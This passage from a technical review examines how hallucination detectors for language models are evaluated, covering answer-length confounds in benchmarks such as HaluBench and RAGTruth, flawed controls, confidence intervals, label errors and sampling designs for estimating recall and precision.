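Semantic entropy beats all three length scores in every column, but sometimes only slightly, as with few-shot Mistral, where it beats the mean length by 0.019. The scores based on ten samples are also not entirely trivial. If a model gives ten different answers because it doesn't know the right one, their lengths will tend to differ too, so the spread of lengths partly measures disagreement, as semantic entropy does. The length of the single answer is a purer baseline, and its few-shot AUROC is lower than that of semantic entropy by 0.10 for Llama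 and 0.04 for Mistral.

The study also finds that Eigenscore correlates with answer length at 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. The correlations are 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy, and 0.84 and −0.42 for perplexity. When false answers tend to be longer, even a perfect detector's scores would correlate with length. With normally distributed lengths and equal numbers of true and false answers, a length score with an AUROC of 0.67 would correlate with a perfect detector's output at about 0.3. Eigenscore's correlations are far higher, which suggests that it largely measures length. The evidence that semantic entropy does so is weaker.

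Santilli and colleagues found length last under model judges, which seems to contradict this result. The two experiments differ in several ways.

| | *The Illusion of Progress* | Santilli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format requested | As brief as possible | A single brief but complete sentence |
| SQuAD passages | Left out | Included in the prompt |
| Question sets | NQ-Open, TriviaQA, SQuAD | The same three and SimpleQA |
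| Judge models | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-72B, and the smaller AlignScore |
| Length scores | One answer, and ten samples | One answer |

The requested answer format may matter most. If a correct answer is usually one or two words, an answer that includes hedging or explanation is noticeably longer. When every answer has to be a full sentence, length is less closely related to whether the answer is true. The few-shot results fit this explanation, since examples of short answers raised the AUROC of length for both models. But this remains a guess, because no experiment has changed only the format.

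The two papers disagree partly because they use different words and compare different detectors. "Competitive" in one and "last" in the other can describe similar results. In the main few-shot comparison, the length of the single answer has the lowest AUROC of the eight scores listed for Llama, but for Mistral it beats perplexity and another entropy score. Santilli and colleagues also tested trained classifiers, which have no counterpart in the other study, and a score's rank depends on which detectors it is compared with.

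Refusals may also raise the AUROC of length. GPT-4o-mini marked 692 of Llama's few-shot responses to the search queries as refusals, and these make up 27% of the responses counted as hallucinated. A refusal is usually a whole sentence, while the examples in the prompt are mostly single words. If every refusal were longer than every correct answer, an AUROC of 0.57 on the false answers would be enough to give length its overall 0.686. For Mistral, however, refusals make up 5% of the hallucinated class on the same questions, and length still has an AUROC of 0.664.

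### Length cues in HaluBench

In constructed test sets, answer length alone can predict the label almost perfectly. The question-answering part of HaluEval supplies about two thirds of HaluBench, and its faithful answers are mostly short names, while its hallucinated ones are mostly long sentences. *FlashAttention with Statistics* reports that word count alone has an AUROC of 0.970 on these 10,000 answers and 0.720 on all of HaluBench.

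The overall AUROC is lower because the cue appears only in HaluEval. If half of the HaluEval answers are hallucinated, 45% of all pairs of one hallucinated and one faithful answer have both answers from HaluEval. The two published AUROCs then imply an average of about 0.51 on the remaining pairs. A detector could therefore get an AUROC of 0.72 on HaluBench by learning a feature of one source and guessing on the rest.

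A word classifier does better, with an AUROC of 0.842 on a held-out part of the full set. Counting characters gives an F1 of 0.785 there, compared with 0.65 for flagging everything. After removing the length cue from the HaluEval answers, the researchers trained 36 detectors on combinations of attention statistics, hidden states and output probabilities, the best of which had an F1 of 0.791. Someone reading only the F1 scores might conclude that counting characters on the original set is about as good as the best trained detector on the cleaned one.

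Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat HaluBench as largely free of such cues. On it, they report AUROCs of about 0.91 for SAPLMA and for their own detector, DRIFT, which compares hidden states between upper layers of the model. The word classifier's AUROC is lower, at 0.842, so the detectors may well pick up something beyond style. But their lead over this baseline, which never sees the source, is only about 0.07, compared with about 0.41 over chance. The 0.07 is a rough estimate, since the AUROCs come from different samples of HaluBench and the word classifier had many more training examples.

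### A control defined on pairs of answers

Hussain and Kantarcioglu include a text-only control called TxTemb. For each question, it converts the hallucinated answer and the reference answer to weighted word counts and computes how similar they are. Its reported AUROC is 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal test set, 0.71 on the medical set MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They flag a detector's result as a likely artefact if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's.

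The formula as written cannot produce these values. Computing an AUROC requires a score for each answer, but the similarity of two answers is a single number for the pair. If the faithful and hallucinated answers to each question both receive that number, the two groups have identical sets of scores, and the AUROC is exactly 0.50.

A different calculation must have produced the published figures. It may have scored each answer by its similarity to the reference. In paired data, the faithful answer is usually the reference itself, so its similarity is 1 and nearly every false answer scores lower. The AUROC would then be close to 1 on any paired set, which fits HaluEval but not the 0.71 on MedHallu. This method would also use the answer key, which no detector has in real use. Another possibility is a word classifier trained on single answers. That would be a sound control, and it could plausibly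 reach about 0.98 on HaluEval, where counting words already gives 0.970.

The reported values for the control also conflict. A figure in the paper shows about 0.50 on both freely generated sets, but the main results table lists 0.77 for HaluBench and no value for RAGTruth. Of the 21 methods with a score on HaluBench, 14 are below 0.77. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also apply the 0.05 rule inconsistently. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT has an AUROC of 0.73 and the control has 0.69, but they count the difference as a confirmed signal.

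A detector can score close to a control without using the same cue, because two scores can both have an AUROC of 0.75 and rank different pairs correctly. The paper's stronger evidence is that DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when answers that Llama-3.3-70B generated freely replaced HaluEval's ready-made ones. The new answers may have been harder for other reasons too, but the drop supports the claim that ready-made answers inflate scores.

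Hussain and Kantarcioglu call RAGTruth unsolved for detectors that read a model's activations, because scores on it are near chance. They state a range of 0.43 to 0.57, but two methods in their results table fall outside it. PRISM scores 0.39, and a method that measures how much activations vary between repeated answers scores 0.78.

Other researchers' results suggest that the near-chance scores are specific to this experiment. *FlashAttention with Statistics* reports an AUROC of 0.720 for character count alone on RAGTruth's question-answering part, and Rathmayr and colleagues averaged 0.86 over the six generators with classifiers on hidden states. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on 400 responses, 80% of their sample of 500, which may be too few for DRIFT because it has 49,164 input features for Llama-3.3-70B. The samples also cover different tasks, and a length cue within question answering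 could disappear when summaries are mixed in.

### Length as a real signal

Removing length differences from a test set can also be a mistake, because wrong answers may be longer in real use. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the answers that the judge labeled wrong were longer for both models. The paper suggests that a model adds context to keep a false answer coherent, and that one error leads to others. Hallucinated answers are also longer in RAGTruth's question-answering part, which consists of ordinary model output.

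Long answers are also more likely to contain an error because they make more claims. In the earlier example with a 2% error rate per claim, 33% of 20-claim answers contained an error, compared with 10% for 5-claim answers. In a set with equal numbers of both, ranking answers by number of claims alone would give an AUROC of 0.68, close to many of the AUROCs for length when a model judge labels the answers. The effect disappears if researchers score single claims instead of whole answers, since every claim has the same 2% chance of being wrong.

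Someone with time to check only some answers in such a stream would be right to start with the long ones. Length is easy to measure, and a detector that uses it is more useful than one that ignores it. HaluEval's length cue is different because it appears only when a short reference answer is paired with a sentence written by ChatGPT, a contrast that no deployed generator would produce.

Even when answer length does predict hallucination, it cannot be used to distinguish a false answer from a true one of the same length, or to find which claim in an answer to check. Length also depends on the prompt. If a developer asks a chatbot for fuller explanations, its answers get longer, and a fixed length threshold will flag more of them whether or not errors have become more common. Researchers who claim that their detector recognises false content therefore need to show that it works among answers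 of similar length, even if length is a legitimate signal in the intended use.

### Matching, stratifying and reporting the gain

*FlashAttention with Statistics* removes the length cue from HaluEval by matching. For each answer length in words, it keeps equal numbers of faithful and hallucinated answers and discards the rest. If there are 900 faithful and 40 hallucinated two-word answers, for instance, 40 of each remain. Both classes then have the same distribution of lengths, so the AUROC of length is 0.500 on the HaluEval part of HaluBench. On the whole of HaluBench, it falls only to 0.586 because the other five sources were not matched, and shorter answers are now slightly more likely to be hallucinated.

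Matching answers by length discards many of them when length strongly predicts the label. Only 1,108 of the 10,000 HaluEval answers remained after matching. These answers are unusual, since they include most of the rare long faithful answers and short hallucinated ones. Matching can also leave other cues in place. On HaluBench, the word classifier still had an AUROC of 0.663 after matching.

Stratifying keeps all the answers but compares only those of similar length. Researchers divide the test set into length bands, compute AUROC within each band, and average the results, weighting each band by its number of pairs of one hallucinated and one faithful answer. In the earlier example with short and long answers, length has a stratified AUROC of 0.50. The real detector has 0.80 among the short answers and 0.60 among the long ones, for an average of 0.68, so it again scores higher than length.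 Its score is still below its true 0.80 because stratifying does not correct the wrong labels on many long answers.

Bands also have to be narrow, because length can still separate the two classes within a wide band. But if a band contains few answers from one class, its AUROC will be unreliable.

Reporting the detector's gain over the baseline leaves the test set unchanged and shows both scores. This suits cases where length is a real signal, because readers can see the detector's full performance and how much of it counting words would achieve. The table uses results from *FlashAttention with Statistics*. The last column gives the best F1 among the 36 trained detectors on each test set, which slightly overstates their performance because the best detector is chosen using the test results.

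| Test set | AUROC, word count | AUROC, word classifier | Best F1 without question or source | Best F1, trained detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluBench, HaluEval part matched | 0.580 | 0.663 | 0.642 | 0.791 |
| RAGTruth, question answering | 0.702 | 0.726 | 0.426 | 0.637 |
| TRIVIA+ | 0.574 | 0.658 | 0.529 | 0.674 |

The trained detectors lead by about 0.15 on the matched HaluBench and on TRIVIA+, and by about 0.21 on RAGTruth. The size of the lead also separates good detectors from poor ones. On HaluBench and TRIVIA+, a detector using seven attention statistics that take little compute scored within 0.04 AUROC of the word classifier, while every detector that used hidden states beat the classifier by more than 0.1.

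The difference between two AUROCs may not show how much a detector adds to answer length. Suppose length has an AUROC of 0.72 and a detector has 0.75. If the detector mostly measures length, a classifier that combines the two will stay near 0.75. If the two scores are independent within the true answers and within the false ones, and each is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the combined classifier will reach about 0.81. Fitting it on training data and testing it on held-out answers shows which case applies.

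## Sample sizes and label errors when hallucinations are rare

The most direct way to measure a detector's precision in real use is to label a random sample of the answers it will check. But at a 2% base rate, 1,000 labelled answers contain only about 20 hallucinations, too few to measure recall well. Even a small rate of labelling errors can also produce as many false hallucination labels as there are real hallucinations.

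### Intervals for recall and FPR

If a detector catches 16 of 20 hallucinations, its measured recall is 0.80, but another sample might have given 0.70 or 0.90. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this uncertainty is. Researchers calculate it so that, over many repeated samples, 95% of the intervals contain the true value. For a share p measured on n items, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

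If a detector catches 16 of 20 hallucinations, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is 58% to 92%, so it might miss twice as many hallucinations as the measured recall suggests. The false positive rate is much more certain because the same sample contains 980 faithful answers. If the detector flags 98 of them, the interval is 8.3% to 12.0%. Precision is then 16 out of 114 flags, or 14%, with an interval of 9% to 22%. Measuring recall to within five percentage points takes about 250 hallucinated answers, which means checking about 12,500 random answers when 2% are hallucinated.

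Perfect scores on small samples are also uncertain. The *HalluPeer* detector that caught all 20 hallucinated reviews has a recall interval of 84% to 100%.

Showing that a detector has a very low FPR takes a large sample of faithful answers. If a detector flags none of n faithful answers, the 95% upper limit on its FPR is about 3/n (the rule of three). A precision of 0.9 at a 2% base rate requires an FPR below 0.0018, so the test needs about 1,650 faithful answers without a single false flag. A detector with half the permitted FPR would still have a 78% chance of raising at least one false flag in that sample and failing the test. With one false flag, the required sample grows to about 2,600.

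Some recent papers report intervals for AUROC. Li and colleagues give an AUROC of 0.762 for one detector on TriviaQA, with an interval of 0.741 to 0.782. On HumanEval, a much smaller programming set, the same detector has an AUROC of 0.867, with a wider interval of 0.726 to 0.970. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) tests detectors on sets of 2,000 items. Its best detector for question answering has an AUROC of 0.873, with an interval of 0.858 to 0.888.

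A test set can be too small to show that a detector has no skill. The near-chance AUROCs that Hussain and Kantarcioglu report on RAGTruth come from only 100 test responses. About 31 of these are in the smaller class, so a detector that guesses has an interval of roughly ±0.12 around an AUROC of 0.50. A measured AUROC of 0.57 could therefore come from guessing, but it could also come from a detector with a true AUROC above 0.65.

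Breaking results down by type of error makes the samples smaller. Kim and colleagues calculate that if a checker has 90% recall on 30 hallucinated references of one type, the interval for that recall is 74% to 98%. With 10 references, it is 55% to 99.8%. With 30 examples of a type, two checkers may have to differ in recall by about 36 percentage points to be reliably told apart. Even on the whole development split, the difference in F1 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 is 0.003, and its interval, −0.015 to +0.022, includes zero.

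### Measuring recall on an enriched set

Measuring recall and FPR on separate sets, as suggested earlier, can save many labels.

1. Collect answers that are more likely to be hallucinated, and label them until there are about 250 hallucinations. If 35% are hallucinated, as in TRIVIA+, this takes about 710 labels.
2. Label 1,000 random answers from real use and measure the FPR on the faithful ones.
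3. Put the two rates into the precision formula with the base rate of interest.

If the detector catches 200 of the 250 hallucinations, the interval for recall is 75% to 84%. If it also wrongly flags 98 of 980 faithful answers, the interval for precision is 12% to 17% at a base rate of exactly 2%. The procedure takes about 1,710 labels instead of 12,500, but it works only if the collected hallucinations resemble those in real use.

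The base rate may then be the largest source of uncertainty. If 20 of the 1,000 random answers are hallucinated, the true base rate could be from 1.3% to 3.1%. That uncertainty alone means the example detector's precision could be from 10% to 20%.

### Sampling by score and reweighting

Developers can also use the detector's scores to decide which answers to label. They divide the answers into score bands, label a random sample from each band, and weight each labelled answer by the number of answers it represents. The table shows this for the detector from the running example on 10,000 answers, 200 of them hallucinated.

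| Score band | Answers | Labelled | Hallucinated among those labelled | Weight | Estimated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,140 | 228 | 32 | 5 | 160 |
| Unflagged, higher scores | 1,860 | 620 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Unflagged, lower scores | 7,000 | 700 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The estimated recall is 160 / 200, or 0.80. Without the weights it would be 32 / 43, or 0.74. A simple random sample would need about 2,150 labels to estimate recall as reliably as these 1,548 do.

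The estimated recall is sensitive to the number of hallucinations found in the lowest band's sample, because each one counts as ten. If that sample had contained three hallucinations instead of one, the estimate would be 0.73.

The savings can be larger when the scores separate the classes well. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) compares the two methods over 1,000 repetitions. Sampling from ten score bands reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014 and the spread of the precision estimates from 0.045 to 0.036. Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, found that sampling by bands needed up to 60% fewer labels to estimate a classifier's accuracy to within a given error.

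Poor scores make the method less efficient, but they do not bias the estimated number of hallucinations, because people still decide every label and the weights correct for the uneven sampling. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) makes this point about classifiers for harmful comments.

### Labelling flagged and unflagged answers

If people already check every flag, those labels require no extra work. In the example, people checking all 1,140 flagged answers would find that 160 are hallucinated, so precision is 14%. But recall remains unknown, because it also depends on how many of the 8,860 unflagged answers are hallucinated. Recall would be 0.94 if 10 of them were, and 0.29 if 400 were.

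Labelling a random tenth of the unflagged answers allows an estimate of recall. This sample of 886 would contain about 4 hallucinations, which implies about 40 misses among all the unflagged answers and a recall of 0.80. The interval is still wide (61% to 91%) because the estimate of misses is based on only four hallucinations. Labelling a random sample of 2,026 answers from the whole stream, the same total number of labels, would give an interval of about 65% to 90%. The first method is therefore mainly useful for estimating recall when the flagged answers would be checked anyway.

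Benchmarks have a similar problem when annotators overlook errors and nobody rechecks the text they passed. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had annotators check each section of chatbot responses to medical questions for errors, and ran GPT-5 as a detector on the same sections. The table shows GPT-5's results on the sections where all annotators agreed, and its results after medical experts had judged the disputed sections.

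| Labels | Sections | Precision of GPT-5 | Recall of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous annotators | 1,339 | 2% | 83% (interval 43% to 100%) |
| With medical experts' decisions | 1,730 | 90% | 71% (interval 67% to 76%) |

The annotators found errors in only 6 of the 1,339 sections in the first row, and GPT-5 flagged 5 of those. The experts later found errors in most of the sections that GPT-5 had seemed to flag wrongly. When the experts' decisions are used as the labels, roughly 40% of sections have an error and a single annotator's recall is only 21%, so errors had seemed rare largely because annotators missed them.

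The revised figures have limits too. GPT-5's comments may have influenced the experts, who saw them before making their final decisions. The experts also reviewed few of the sections that both the annotators and GPT-5 had passed, so the 71% recall is measured mostly on errors that the annotators or GPT-5 had already found. A new detector that finds a different error would be marked wrong. When Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 again without having experts review its new flags, both precision and recall were lower.

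Missing labels also affect other datasets. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a re-annotation in which a language model suggested possible errors and people checked them. The number of labelled errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131.

### Wrong labels on faithful answers

Suppose a labelling rule catches every hallucination but wrongly marks 2% of faithful answers as hallucinated. At a 2% base rate, 1,000 answers contain 20 hallucinations and 980 faithful answers. The rule marks all 20 hallucinations and about 20 faithful answers, so about half of the answers it labels as hallucinated are faithful.

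If the detector's errors are independent of the labelling errors, it flags 80% of the real hallucinations and 10% of the wrongly labelled answers. With h for the share of labelled hallucinations that are real,

measured recall = hR + (1 − h)F

With h = 0.505, this gives 0.505 × 0.80 + 0.495 × 0.10, or 0.45. A true AUROC of 0.90 would appear as 0.70 under the earlier formula for AUROC with independent label errors.

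Researchers can correct for these errors by rechecking the only about 40 answers labelled hallucinated. This gives them h, which they can use to solve the formula for R. Finding hallucinations that the rule missed is harder, because they are spread among 960 answers labelled faithful. If the rule missed 20% of hallucinations at random and made no other errors, measured recall would stay at 0.80, but measured precision would fall from 0.14 to 0.11 because some correct flags would count as false positives.

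In practice, labelling rules often have error rates well above 2%. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared automatic labels with human labels on 900 answers, 401 of them hallucinated. They used GPT-5-mini as a judge with two prompts. Under one prompt, anything missing from the short reference answer counted as a hallucination. Under the other, only contradictions and false claims counted.

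| Prompt for GPT-5-mini | Faithful answers wrongly marked | Hallucinated answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Must be supported by the reference | 255 of 499 (51%) | 15 of 401 (4%) |
| Must be factually correct | 58 of 499 (12%) | 66 of 401 (16%) |

The second prompt is much better, but its error rates would still be far too high for a test set with a 2% base rate. Only about 13% of the labelled hallucinations would be real, and the running detector's measured recall would be 0.19. On the sets that Valjakka and colleagues used, where 45% of answers are hallucinated, the same label errors distort the results much less.

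Human labels also contain errors. Researchers often measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Valjakka and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 on 300 answers, with an interval of 0.73 to 0.88. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) reports kappas of 0.94 to 0.98 for the responses of 17 models, which two annotators checked against verified answers and evidence. In Cecil and Freedman's study, a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.15 for first-pass annotators.

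Percent agreement between annotators can be misleading when hallucinations are rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 20 of 1,000 answers as hallucinated, but only 10 of these are the same. They agree on 98% of the answers, yet only half of the answers each one marked were also marked by the other, and kappa is 0.49. *RAGBench* (2024) reports 93% agreement between its GPT-4 labels and human labels. That rate would mean 70 disagreements per 1,000 answers, more than three times the number of hallucinations at a 2% base rate.

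### Errors shared by the detector and the labels

The calculation above assumed independent errors, but a detector and a labelling rule can share errors, as in the earlier example with answer length. The table shows how shared errors affect the results for the detector in our running example when the rule wrongly marks 2% of faithful answers as hallucinated. The detector raises the same 114 flags per 1,000 answers in every row.

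| Labels | Measured recall | Measured FPR | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Errors independent of the detector | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Detector flags every wrongly labelled answer | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Detector flags no wrongly labelled answer | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

When the errors are fully shared, the detector appears better than it is on all three metrics. Its measured precision is more than twice the true value.

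Kim and colleagues audited HALLMARK's labels and found errors that detectors shared. In the development split, 27 references labelled hallucinated turned out to describe real papers, which reduced the number of hallucinated entries from 633 to 606. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had also flagged 19 of the 27 as hallucinated, and Claude Opus 4.7 had flagged 8. On the corrected labels, Sonnet's false positive rate is 16.1% and Opus's is 15.4%. On the old labels, Sonnet's would have been about 13% and Opus's about 15%, so Sonnet would have appeared less prone to false alarms than Opus.

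An audit that rechecks only the cases where a detector and the labels disagree cannot find the cases where both are wrong. To find those, researchers also need to recheck a random sample of the cases where the two agree, preferably with reviewers who have seen neither the label nor the detector's output.

### Answers to the same question

The intervals above treat every answer as independent. But if several models answer the same question, a detector that misjudges one answer is likely to misjudge the others, for instance because the topic is obscure. The same applies to claims from the same document. A test set with many answers per question therefore contains less information than its size suggests.

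A standard correction, which *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies to model comparisons, divides the number of items by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose the 20 hallucinations in a test set come from five documents with four each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 2.5, so the 20 hallucinations provide as much information as 8 independent ones. The interval for a recall of 80% widens from 58–92% to about 45–95%.

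Researchers who do not know ρ can use a grouped bootstrap. They draw whole questions or documents at random with replacement, keep all the answers for each, and recompute the metric. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing single answers instead would treat related answers as independent and usually make the interval too narrow.

The grouped bootstrap still needs enough groups that contain hallucinations. If a detector catches every hallucination in a small test set, every resample also has a recall of 100%, so the interval has zero width. The Wilson interval, with the number of groups as n, is a cautious alternative. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a paper on harmful model behaviour, uses it for 670 outputs from 52 prompts whose individual judgments were no longer available. For a measured rate of 20%,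 the interval would be 17% to 23% with n = 670, but 11% to 33% with n = 52.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) resamples whole queries 2,000 times to get intervals for its detectors' AUROCs. On each of its seven datasets, the leading method's interval overlaps at least one competitor's. This overlap does not prove that the two detectors are equally good. Because both were tested on the same queries, computing the difference between their AUROCs in each resample gives a more sensitive comparison.

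*FlashAttention with Statistics* warns that differences in F1 are quite uncertain because its benchmarks have only 150 to 546 test groups each. The paper tests whether adding attention statistics improves detectors on three benchmarks with four model sizes. The detector with the best F1 uses these statistics in all 12 combinations of benchmark and model size, but adding them produces a statistically significant improvement in only 6 after correction for multiple comparisons.
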